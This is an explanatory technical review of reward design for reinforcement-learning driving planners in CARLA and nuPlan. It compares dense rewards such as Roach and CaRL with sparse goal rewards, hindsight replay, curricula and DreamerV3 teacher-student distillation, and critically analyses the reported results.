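In CARLA, the time-to-collision and discomfort factors stay in force for 500 steps, or 50 seconds, after a violation.

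More serious faults end the episode, so the car can earn no further reward. These faults are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying 30 metres from the route, and standing still for over 90 seconds. The terminal penalty *T* is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the other faults.

On a 1 km route, for example, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 1 metre per step, which is 0.1% of the route and earns 0.1 points. If the car is halfway between the lane centre and the marking, and has recently come too close to another vehicle, it earns

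$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$$

If the car also hits something during that step, it gets 0.025 − 1 = −0.975 and the episode ends. A drive without faults earns 100 points in total.

This reward stays close to the deployment metric but is still dense, because the car gets points at every step in which it makes lawful progress.

One of the three principles Jaeger and colleagues give for the design is that the total reward should be finite. The route is worth only 100 points, and a car earns none of them while stopped at a traffic light, whatever the light's colour.

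They also want the reward to specify what the car should achieve, not how it should drive, so they removed the desired speed and the rules that set it. The lane-centre factor doesn't quite fit this principle, but they kept it because the car otherwise ignored lanes and drove anywhere on the road surface. The factor does much less harm than an ordinary lane-centre penalty. It can only reduce points for progress, so a parked car earns nothing for being well centred. It also uses the nearest lane centre, so a car that overtakes in a neighbouring lane loses points mainly while it crosses the marking.

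The remaining principle is that the best policy under the reward should also be the best under the metric. A car that completes its route without any fault gets the highest possible reward and the highest possible driving score. The reward and the metric agree less exactly on the imperfect policies that training produces. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that earns 0.1 points per step can get at most 10 discounted points from the rest of its route, however long the route is. A crash therefore reduces the training objective by at most about 11 points, even if it leaves 80% of the route undriven.

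The reward also fails the parked-car check that Knox and colleagues applied in their audit, because it ranks a car that crashes above one that never moves. A car that drives well until it crashes halfway through the route scores 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty small so that an unskilled policy does not lose points by starting to drive. The driving score, the metric for this task, has the same flaw because it ranks the two cars in the same order.

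### The effect of larger mini-batches

Both rewards were used with PPO, in which the current policy drives for a fixed number of steps. PPO then splits the recorded steps into mini-batches and updates the policy once for each. A larger mini-batch averages each update over more experience. It also lets many copies of the simulator collect data in parallel, which is the practical way to train on hundreds of millions of steps.

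Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with each reward at two mini-batch sizes. They trained five policies from different random seeds for each combination and evaluated each policy three times. Their test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km in six CARLA towns, with 5 to 21 staged hazards on each route. The table shows the average driving score and the standard deviation across seeds:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
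|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The results for the smaller mini-batch support the older view that a simple reward gives too little guidance. With the larger mini-batch, the simple reward did better than the Roach reward. The policies trained on the Roach reward did not drive at all on many routes, and by the end of training they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

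Under this formula, standing still is attractive because a policy has to steer fairly well before driving scores higher. On a clear road, a stationary car in the lane centre gets 0 points per step. A beginner policy that drives at 3 m/s, 1 metre off centre and 0.2 radians off course, gets 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2. Under the route-completion reward, a stationary car also gets 0, but a beginner gains points for any progress it makes inside its lane.

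Changing the mini-batch size does not change the reward, the metric or the roads, so the fall from 34 to 2 must come from the training process, which got stuck far from the best policy under the Roach reward. The experiment provides less evidence about whether that best policy would drive well.

The reason the larger mini-batch had this effect is uncertain. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more data smooths the updates and removes random variation that might otherwise move the policy away from a poor solution. But they enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as many steps before each round of learning. If the total number of steps stayed the same, as their setup implies, the policy received only a quarter as many updates, and the Roach policies may have needed more updates to learn to steer. The simple reward did better despite the same reduction, so the two rewards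 clearly respond differently to the change, but the experiment does not separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of fewer updates.

At the best mini-batch size for each reward, the simple reward leads by only 4 points, 38 to 34. With five seeds and this much variation between them, that difference could be due to chance. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it works with large mini-batches, so it can use far more data.

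### Training on 300 million steps

Jaeger and colleagues then trained with 128 copies of CARLA for a week on one server with eight GPUs:

| Training steps | Mini-batch | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,024 | 31 ± 7 | 63% ± 8 |
| 300 million | 16,384 | 64 ± 2 | 82% ± 1 |

The larger run used 30 times as much data but, judging by the two runs' settings, fewer than twice as many updates (about 55,000 versus 29,000). The final policy, also called CaRL, comes from this run, and its scores are averages over three seeds.

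The 10-million-step policy scores below the 38 in the earlier experiment because the group had changed the input. The new image shows 78 metres of road ahead instead of 30, and marks the planned route only inside intersections so that the policy can choose its own lane elsewhere. At 10 million steps, this change lowered the driving score from 41 to 31 but also reduced collisions with vehicles by about a third. More training recovered much of the lost route completion. Choices unrelated to the reward can therefore have a large effect on the score.

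There was no matching 300-million-step run with the Roach reward. Training with that reward had already failed at a mini-batch size of 1,024, and a run at 256 would have needed millions of updates. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the simple reward made this way of scaling up possible, but it doesn't show how well a many-term reward would do with the same amount of data and a suitable training method.

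### Comparison with other planners

The group compared CaRL with four other planners on longest6 v2:

| Planner | How it works | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning with a world model | 7 | 39% |

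The 42-point lead over Roach reflects other differences as well as the reward. The comparison uses Roach's original training settings. Switching to settings developed for Atari games, with the same reward, had already raised Roach's score from 22 to 34. CaRL also had a different input, a modified network and 30 times as much data. Roach's original tests were easier because they used the leaderboard's routes without its staged hazards.

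Think2Drive trains its policy mostly inside a world model, a learned model that predicts the observations and rewards that follow from actions. Its reward, like Roach's, sums terms for speed, progress, distance from the route and steering. Think2Drive's developers never released it, as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) also notes, so Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They had to guess several settings, and a better reconstruction might score well above 7.

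They also doubt Think2Drive's published driving score of 56.8 on what its developers called the official test routes. The public validation routes contain about 90 hazards each, and Think2Drive's reported success rate was 84% per hazard. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.65, the average factor per hazard is

$$0.84 \times 1 + 0.16 \times 0.65 = 0.944$$

Over 90 hazards, this gives 0.944⁹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or a driving score of about 0.6 out of 100. Jaeger and colleagues got the same result from a simulation. They conclude that Think2Drive's developers probably used different or modified routes. If so, the published score is not comparable with others.

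PDM-Lite beat CaRL by 9 points, but it used information that no perception system could supply. It reads from the test software which type of hazard is coming and how it is set up, then applies rules written for that type. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4 km/h, which may have helped it avoid collisions. CaRL's low route completion explains much of the difference in score. Its most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind in scenarios where another car ran a red light. CARLA counts these rear-end collisions as the fault of the car under test.

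All five planners receive exact information about the surrounding traffic, so the scores measure planning without errors from cameras and other sensors. CaRL trained in the towns where it was tested, so unfamiliar roads probably don't explain its remaining failures. For the same reason, the test gives little evidence of how CaRL would drive elsewhere.

### A different metric in nuPlan

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL in nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recorded real drives and runs each scene for 15 seconds. Some failures, such as causing a collision, reduce the closed-loop score to zero. Otherwise the score depends largely on a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision, compliance with speed limits and comfort. Other road users repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive version of the test, while in the reactive version other vehicles respond to the traffic around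 them.

The route-completion reward needed a major addition here. A car can finish its route before the 15 seconds are over, after which it has nothing to gain by avoiding a crash. The group found that policies drove aggressively to make quick progress. They therefore gave 60% of the weight to a survival bonus:

$$r^*_t = 0.4\,r_t + \frac{0.6 \times 100}{150}$$

A car now earns 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps in a scene, as long as the episode continues. A car that stands still for the whole scene can collect 60 points, and one that lasts the whole scene and completes its route without faults gets 100. The bonus changes the result of the parked-car check, because a car that crashes halfway through both its route and the scene earns 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6, less than the parked car.

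In a second version, the group gave up the simple reward and copied the metric more closely. They added separate points for time-to-collision, speed limits and comfort, with the same weights as in the closed-loop score, and doubled the training data to 1 billion steps. On Val14, a set of 1,118 test scenes, the results were:

| Planner | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
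| CaRL, route completion and survival bonus | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL, terms copied from the metric | 93.9 | 93.1 |

The many-term version did best in nuPlan, though the extra data may account for some of its gain. In CARLA, a reward of this kind did worse in preliminary experiments, because a stationary car gets the maximum score for comfort, speed and time-to-collision, and the policy got stuck standing still. In nuPlan, the car begins each scene already moving at the recorded human speed, so the policy can't start by standing still. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the many-term version only for getting the highest score in nuPlan.

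GIGAFLOW handles reward weights differently. It trains one policy on many random combinations of weights and gives the policy the current weights as an input, so developers can choose the weights after training. GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 in reactive traffic, slightly above CaRL's 93.1, but used 1 trillion training steps, about 1,000 times as many as CaRL. Its simulator is so fast that the two used similar total compute.

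*DriveZero* (2026) has since reported higher scores on the same scenes for its reinforcement learning planner, 95.2 in non-reactive and 94.3 in reactive traffic.

### Later tests and uses of the reward

CaRL has had mixed results in other groups' tests. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compared several planners in CARLA and found that CaRL had the best infraction score, 0.87, among those with exact perception. PlanT 2.0, which learns by imitating PDM-Lite, had the highest driving score, 75.1, and PDM-Lite scored 72.0. As in the original tests, CaRL was better at avoiding infractions than at finishing routes.

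*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the Roach reward and changed the policy's output. The policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways position, and a separate program turns these into a smooth path that the car can follow. On an older CARLA benchmark, it achieved a driving score of 80, compared with 75 for Roach and 58 for the released CaRL policy. Lim and colleagues warn that the comparison with CaRL is not fully fair, because CaRL was trained with a different car model and a different version of CARLA. The result is stronger evidence that a policy trained on the Roach reward can be improved without changing the reward than that the Roach reward is better than CaRL's.

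*Shift & Drift* (2026) tested planners developed for nuPlan in new cities, where CaRL's score fell from 93.9 to 72.6. The starting score of 93.9 matches that of the version whose reward copies the metric, so the test does not show how well training with the route-completion reward carries over to new cities.

In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) adopted the idea of rewarding progress and ran their simulator-trained policy on a test track. Every positive term in their reward, apart from a bonus for stopping at the goal, is proportional to progress along the route. But they subtract penalties for jerky driving and unsafe speeds instead of multiplying the reward by factors, and they favour a target speed and alignment with the path, so the reward again partly specifies how to drive.

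They also changed two training settings that affect how much crashes influence the policy. They set the discount factor to 1, so that distant rewards keep their full value and the policy gains less by hurrying. They also started with mild penalties for collisions and other bad driving and raised them over the first 2% of training, so that the policy would not learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues had proposed a rising collision penalty for the same reason but had not tried it.

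After 1 billion simulated steps, the policy drove two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 km on a 3 km track, at up to 33.6 km/h and without human intervention. The track had hairpin bends, barriers and stretches of tall grass. On its last lap, in rain and fading light, one vehicle stopped at a gap it had driven through on the previous lap, because its perception system now showed the gap as too narrow. Steinecker and colleagues did not train a policy on another reward for comparison, and they leave moving traffic to future work.

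## Learning from reaching the goal alone

A designer can leave out hand-written driving terms and reward the policy only for reaching its destination. Unlike the route-completion reward of Jaeger and colleagues, which increases with every metre of progress, this reward gives nothing along the way, so a car can't collect points by crawling along the lane centre. But an untrained policy rarely arrives, so it seldom receives a reward to learn from.

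### How rarely random driving reaches a distant goal

Suppose that random steering keeps a car on the road for 10 metres half of the time, and that a failed attempt lasts 4 seconds on average. The chance of reaching a goal *d* metres away is then (1/2) to the power of *d*/10:

| Distance to goal | Chance per attempt | Simulated driving before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 1 in 4 | 16 seconds |
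| 100 m | 1 in 1,024 | 68 minutes |
| 200 m | 1 in 1 million | 49 days |
| 300 m | 1 in 1.1 billion | 136 years |

The two assumptions are invented, but any fixed risk of failure per metre makes success exponentially less likely as the route gets longer. Until the first success, a car that leaves the road at once earns the same reward as one that almost arrives, so the reward gives no basis for preferring the second.

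A success is also hard to learn from, because the algorithm has to work out which actions contributed to it (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). A 200-metre drive at 5 m/s, with ten decisions a second, consists of 400 actions and ends in a single reward.

### Moving the goal away one metre at a time

In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) trained policies in CARLA with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within a time limit and 0 otherwise. They used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, starting with goals that random driving can reach. The goal began 1 metre away. Each success moved it 1 metre further and each failure brought it 1 metre closer, until the car could reach a goal at 100 metres.

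The car had to pass within 1 metre of the goal point, heading within 15 degrees of the road's direction, so that it arrived in a good position to continue. The policies' inputs were a top-down map, the car's speed and the goal's position. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate policies for driving straight, turning left and turning right, and a navigation system switched between them. A single policy for all three manoeuvres got stuck at goals about 40 metres away.

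They tested the policies on unseen tracks in two CARLA towns, over 100 runs, and repeated the training without some of its features:

| Version | 20 m | 50 m | 100 m | 200 m | 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 85% | 82% | 66% | 41% |
| Goal never moves closer after a failure | 51% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Same time limit for every distance | 36% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No limits on position or angle at the goal | 87% | 44% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

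The policies could therefore reach goals two or three times as far away as any in training. If the chance of success over each 100 metres were an independent 82%, the success rates would be 67% at 200 metres and 55% at 300. The 200-metre result fits this pattern, and the 300-metre result is somewhat worse. However, learning from this reward depended on all three features in the table, since removing any one of them cut success at 100 metres to 11% or less. The roads also had no other vehicles or pedestrians.

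The cars learned to stay on the road and slow down before turns, although the reward included no term for either. They also weaved a little and cut corners, which saved time but broke traffic rules. Agarwal and colleagues describe corner-cutting as efficient driving that a penalty for leaving the lane centre would prevent. It would count against the cars on a benchmark that counts lane infractions.

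The reward left out lane position, comfort and traffic rules, and it depended on speed only indirectly. The cars averaged 10.5 km/h, just above the 9 km/h needed to cover 100 metres within the 40-second limit, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute the cars' speed to that limit. But the discount factor of 0.99 also favoured faster driving. At ten steps a second, discounting multiplies the reward for reaching the goal by 0.13 if the car arrives after 20 seconds, and by only 0.018 if it arrives after 40. The cars' policy was therefore probably far from the best one under this reward, perhaps because training stopped once they could reach the 100-metre goal.

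### Treating a failed drive as a success somewhere else

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from failures without moving the original goal. In a driving version, it would work like this:

1. The policy receives a goal as part of its input, such as a petrol station 200 metres away. The car takes a wrong turn and ends up in a side street.
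2. The algorithm stores every step of the drive in a memory, with the petrol station as the goal. Each step has a reward of −1 because the car has not reached it.
3. The algorithm stores the same steps again with the side street as the goal and recalculates the rewards. The step on which the car arrives there now gets 0.
4. The algorithm trains on random samples of both kinds. The policy learns how to reach the side street, and after many such drives it can reach more distant places, including the petrol station.

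Changing the goal after a drive is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy chooses, but not how the car responds to them. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for a different goal. PPO can't do this directly because it learns from the current policy's recent drives.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested hindsight replay on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a target. With the sparse reward alone, their standard algorithm could not solve any of the tasks. With hindsight replay, it solved all three almost perfectly. They also tried several dense rewards based on the object's distance from the target, and these failed on every task with or without hindsight replay. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced its reward. This resembles the car that learns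 to stay parked because its first attempts at driving end in crashes.

A car can reach a location by crashing there. If the recalculated reward depends only on the car's position, driving into a wall counts as a success. The designer therefore has to define success so that it excludes collisions.

When outcomes depend on chance, hindsight replay can also overestimate how often a risky action succeeds. Suppose a car that runs a red light gets hit 25% of the time. The algorithm can substitute a goal beyond the junction only for drives in which the car survived. Running the light succeeds in all of those relabelled drives, although its true success rate is 75%. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this survivorship bias on a small grid where a shortcut had a 75% chance of disabling a robot. Hindsight replay learned to take the shortcut and succeeded less often than ordinary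 learning did. *USHER* corrects the bias by reweighting the stored steps.

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight replay has no such bias when the same action always has the same result. Hindsight replay therefore suits parking among fixed obstacles better than driving in traffic. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) uses it for this kind of parking task, with robots that steer both axles. Such a robot often has to move away from its goal to line up with it, and a reward based on distance would penalise that. The paper's reward also deducts 10 points for coming within 5 cm of an obstacle, so it is not purely sparse.

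### Slower training, better final policies

The robot-arm results leave open whether a sparse reward produces a better policy when a dense reward also works. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied this outside driving. Their main task was Reacher, in which a simulated two-joint arm moves its fingertip to a target. They compared three rewards:

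- The guiding reward subtracts the distance to the target at each step and gives 1 point per step inside it.
- The contact reward gives 1 point per step inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
- The minimum-time reward is −1 per step until the fingertip comes almost to rest inside the target, which ends the episode.

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 policies with each reward and evaluated each policy on 500 episodes. Learning was fastest with the guiding reward, and slowest and most variable with the minimum-time reward. Yet the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the guiding-reward policies on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they even earned more guiding reward than the policies trained with it.

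However, the rewards differed in more than density. Only the minimum-time task required the arm to nearly stop, which could explain why its policies also stayed inside the target longer. On two real robot arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a sparse reward slowed training on a crystal-alignment task but led to the same final performance as a dense one.

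Vasan and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that a sparse reward will work if the untrained policy reaches the goal by chance at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. All four of their real robots met this standard and learned from camera images in about one to four and a half hours of experience. In the random-driving example above, 20,000 steps at ten per second allow 500 attempts, so the chance of success would have to be 1 in 50, which corresponds to a goal about 56 metres away.

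In driving, a minimum-time reward can favor crashing. If a crash ends the episode, a car that crashes after 50 steps scores −50, while one that arrives after 400 steps scores −400. Vasan and colleagues avoid a similar problem with time limits by resetting the arm, applying a penalty for the reset and continuing the same episode until the arm succeeds. A designer could treat crashes the same way, but would have to choose the size of the penalty, which would determine how many crashes are acceptable under the reward.

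### Changing the reward during training

The 2021 curriculum changed the distance to the goal but kept the same reward, so the policy finished training on the sparse objective. A designer could also use dense terms early in training and remove them later. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) changes the reward during training, but in the opposite direction.

CORAL trains a policy in CARLA in five stages, with longer routes and different reward weights at each stage. The table shows the first, middle and last stages:

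| Route length | Progress | Route following | Suitable speed | Smoothness | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 40–70 m | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100–150 m | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Every term except progress has its highest weight at the end of the schedule. In the last stage, the bonus for arriving is 1,300 points on a 125-metre route. That drive takes 385 steps at the top target speed, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the bonus is worth only 27 points at the start of the drive. A car that follows its route exactly at the target speed also earns 1.9 points per step, worth 186 points at the start of the drive. Driving style therefore counts for much more than arrival in the final objective.

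It still helped the policy to arrive. Saleem and Kim trained one policy with each combination of the two schedules and tested all four on the same 100 routes of 100–150 metres:

| | Routes get longer | Full-length routes throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change | 99% success | 90% success |
| Final weights throughout | 72% success | 55% success |

The gains are large, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the roads had no traffic. No version removed the style terms in a final stage, so the experiment does not show whether the policy still needed them by then.

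The success rate also doesn't measure whether the car obeys traffic lights. Across eight towns, the final policy ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met (35%), even though the weight on traffic rules had risen to its maximum. The penalty for running a light is 8 points, about what the car earns in three steps of perfect driving. The car could therefore lose more reward by waiting than by running the light, although Saleem and Kim also reward correct stops and did not test this explanation.

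### Where goal rewards have worked in traffic

Almost purely sparse rewards have worked in traffic when the goals were close and the simulator could run billions of steps. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, gave 1 point for reaching the goal and deducted 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars in a scene. The scenes came from recorded traffic and lasted 9 seconds, so a car driving at random could reach many of the goals.

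After a day of training on one GPU, the cars reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 unseen scenes, and 0.44% of the cars collided. Excluding cars that started almost at their goals, the success rate was 99.4%. Goals were rarely behind the cars in the training data, and when Cornelisse and colleagues placed them there, the success rate fell to 53.5%. The scenes had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

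Longer drives have been much harder to learn from reaching the goal alone. Training with only a sparse reward failed for Khanzada and Kwon, who got better results by giving the policy a world model learned with dense rewards.

Training for longer does not make up for what the reward leaves out. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained cars for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The cars completed 99.9% of their routes in self-play, but they drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. Discounting encourages such haste because it makes the goal reward worth more the sooner a car reaches it.

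Cars can also fail to learn conventions between drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) rewarded cars for reaching a series of waypoints, penalized them for collisions and running red lights, and added small dense terms for lane position and heading. They did not reward giving way at stop lines. They tested the policy in 63 scenes where two cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The cars avoided a collision in every scene, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one scene. The cars could avoid each other without the rule because the same policy drove both, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

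## A teacher trained on dense rewards and a student trained on success

A reward for success alone gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from, while a dense reward can teach it the wrong habits. To try to avoid both problems, Khanzada and Kwon first trained a teacher on a dense reward. They then trained a student whose policy was rewarded only for success, but whose predictions of what would happen next had to agree with the teacher's. The student did better than the teacher on new roads in CARLA, though it still failed on half of the lane-following drives and 94% of the overtaking drives.

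### Learning to drive inside a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will follow from each action. A policy can practise on these predictions, which is much faster than running a driving simulator for every step. Khanzada and Kwon's teacher and student both use DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. In the driving version, the world model works like this:

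1. An encoder compresses each 128 × 128 image into a code, *z*, made of 32 variables that can each take one of 32 values.
2. A sequence model keeps a memory, *h*, of 4,096 numbers. It updates the memory at each step from the previous memory, code and action. The memory can hold things that no single image shows, such as the speed of another car.
3. Before the next image arrives, a predictor guesses its code from the memory alone. When the image arrives, the encoder supplies the actual code, and training reduces the difference between the two.
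4. Further networks take *h* and *z* together, which make up the latent state, and use them to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, and redraw the image. Redrawing the image forces the latent state to keep information about the whole scene.

With *x* for the image and *a* for the action, the first three parts are

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

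Here *p* is the model's expectation before it receives the image, and *q* is its interpretation afterwards.

To train the policy, the algorithm takes a latent state from a remembered drive and lets the policy choose an action. The world model predicts the next latent state and the reward, the policy chooses again, and so on for 15 steps. A critic, *v*, then estimates all the rewards that would follow. Leaving out a refinement that averages over shorter horizons, the return of this imagined drive is

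$$\hat{r}_1 + \gamma \hat{r}_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{14}\hat{r}_{15} + \gamma^{15} v(s_{15})$$

Actions become more likely if they lead to a higher return than the critic predicted. Meanwhile, the policy keeps driving in the simulator to collect new experience for the world model. After training, the policy still gets its latent state from the encoder and the memory, but it acts without predicting possible futures.

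Fifteen steps are 1.5 seconds of driving, or about 8 metres at 20 km/h, so an imagined drive reaches the goal only if it starts close by. From farther away, a policy rewarded only for success depends on the critic, which has to learn the value of positions near the goal first and then of positions farther back along the route. A dense reward gives feedback on nearly every imagined step.

### The rewards for each task

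Khanzada and Kwon also studied overtaking, for which they wrote a dense and a sparse reward like the lane-following pair described earlier:

| Task | Teacher's reward | Student's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | Penalties for poor lane keeping, stalling and collisions; points for progress and speed; 200 for arriving | 1 for arriving without a collision, otherwise 0 |
| Overtaking | Points for progress and for a speed near 5 m/s; penalties for stalling and for changing lanes too early; 200 for passing the other car; 200 for passing it and returning to the original lane; −500 for a collision | 1 for a successful overtake, otherwise 0 |

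The overtaking reward gives the teacher 200 points for half of the manoeuvre, so the teacher keeps those points if it passes the other car but then stays in the wrong lane.

### Training the student to share the teacher's predictions

In the first stage, Khanzada and Kwon trained the teacher's world model, policy and critic on the dense reward. They then froze the entire teacher.

The student starts with random weights. Its training repeats four steps:

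1. The student's policy drives in CARLA, and the algorithm stores the images, actions and sparse rewards.
2. The frozen teacher model and the student model both process these images and actions, and each produces its own latent states.
3. The algorithm updates the student model so that it predicts the images and sparse rewards better and its latent states come closer to the teacher's.
4. The student's policy and critic train on imagined drives inside the student's own world model, using its predictions of the sparse reward.

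The loss for the student's world model, which training makes as small as possible, is roughly

$$L = L_{\text{model}} + \lVert h^{\text{teacher}} - h^{\text{student}} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}(q^{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, q^{\text{student}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, p^{\text{student}})$$

The first term is the ordinary DreamerV3 loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The term with *q* makes the student interpret the current image as the teacher does, and the term with *p* makes it expect the same next state as the teacher. Khanzada and Kwon gave all the matching terms a weight of 1. They also list a second squared difference, which applies to the memory when the model predicts ahead.

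The teacher's model needs only images and actions to produce latent states, so it can process drives that the teacher never made and that have no dense reward. Transferring what one network has learned to another in this way is called distillation. Many distillation methods train the student to copy the teacher's actions or its estimates of future reward, but this loss includes neither, so the student's policy must learn to drive from the sparse reward.

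### Lane following on empty roads

For lane following, Khanzada and Kwon used Town07, a rural CARLA map with winding roads. They divided one long route into sections for training and kept other routes for testing. The roads had no other vehicles or pedestrians. The policy chose from ten actions, which combined two throttle settings with five steering angles, so the car could slow down only by coasting. The inputs were the top-down image and two signals for collisions and lane crossings. The inputs did not include the assigned route, so a policy could not tell which way to turn if a new route reached a junction.

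The group compared the teacher and the student with three other versions, all built on DreamerV3. One had only the sparse reward, one added hindsight replay, which relabels failed drives as successes at reaching other goals, and one combined hindsight replay with distillation. The table shows averages over three random seeds:

| Version | Success, training routes | Success, new routes | Collisions per km, training routes | Collisions per km, new routes |
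|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, dense reward | 69.5% | 40.3% | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Sparse reward only | 0% | 1.2% | 25.0 | 22.9 |
| Sparse reward, hindsight replay | 66.3% | 45.5% | 0.5 | 16.9 |
| Student, sparse reward and distillation | 92.5% | 49.5% | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Student with hindsight replay | 0% | 1.7% | 26.4 | 17.3 |

On new routes, the student succeeded 9.2 percentage points more often than the teacher, which Khanzada and Kwon report as a relative improvement of about 23%. The standard deviations across seeds were 2 points or less, so random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the difference. The student's lead over hindsight replay was only 4 points and is less certain, but the student also had far fewer collisions.

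On new routes, the student drove hardly any farther between collisions than the teacher, about 103 metres compared with about 100. Both collided this often even though there was no traffic. The student's advantage was much larger on the training routes, where the student succeeded in 92.5% of episodes and drove about 2.4 km per collision. Unfamiliar roads cannot explain the teacher's failures on the training routes.

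The result for the sparse reward alone is weak evidence of what such a reward could achieve with more training. Each version had 100,000 updates. The paper's settings list 512 updates per simulator step, which cannot be meant literally, because 100,000 updates would then require less than 20 seconds of driving. If 512 is the number of remembered steps replayed for each new one, as is usual for Dreamer, each version had about 200,000 steps, or five and a half hours of driving. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 100 million steps to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from sparse rewards, and that task also rewarded earlier items, such as tools.

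### Overtaking one scripted car

In the overtaking task, set in Town04, the policy's car started behind a slower car and had to pass it, return to the original lane and cross a finish line. The slower car followed its lane and swung slightly from side to side when the policy's car came within 20 metres. There was no other traffic, so the task left out the main danger of overtaking on an ordinary road, which is misjudging a gap between oncoming cars.

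| Version | Success, training routes | Success, new routes | Completed overtakes, training routes | Completed overtakes, new routes | Collisions per km, training routes | Collisions per km, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, dense reward | 95.3% | 0.23% | 71.2% | 0.7% | 2.9 | 28.5 |
| Sparse reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36.1 | 25.7 |
| Sparse reward, hindsight replay | 1.1% | 0.34% | 13.3% | 0.2% | 17.0 | 20.5 |
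| Student, sparse reward and distillation | 93.2% | 6.17% | 93.3% | 11.0% | 6.1 | 27.3 |
| Student with hindsight replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 79.9 | 40.1 |

On new routes, the student's success rate was about 6 percentage points higher than the teacher's, but the student still failed in 94% of episodes and had a collision about every 37 metres. Khanzada and Kwon emphasise that the student's rate was 27 times the teacher's. This is correct, but the teacher almost never succeeded, so a small change in its rate would change the ratio a lot. If the teacher's rate were one standard deviation higher, at 0.45%, the student's would be 14 times as high.

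The meaning of "success" in this task is unclear. Khanzada and Kwon define it in one place as reaching the goal area in time without a collision, and in another as completing a full overtake without a collision. The teacher succeeded in 95.3% of training-route episodes but completed an overtake in only 71.2%, so at least 24% of episodes counted as successes without a completed overtake. If the sparse reward counted success the same way, the student could also have earned it without overtaking.

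Completed overtakes are therefore a better measure of the skill. The student completed overtakes more often than the teacher on both sets of routes, and finished a larger share of those it began. On new routes, the student passed the other car in 19.6% of episodes and completed the overtake in 11.0%, or more than half of its attempts. The teacher passed in 8.3% of episodes and completed about one in twelve of its attempts. The version with hindsight replay passed in 44.6% of episodes but hardly ever returned to its lane.

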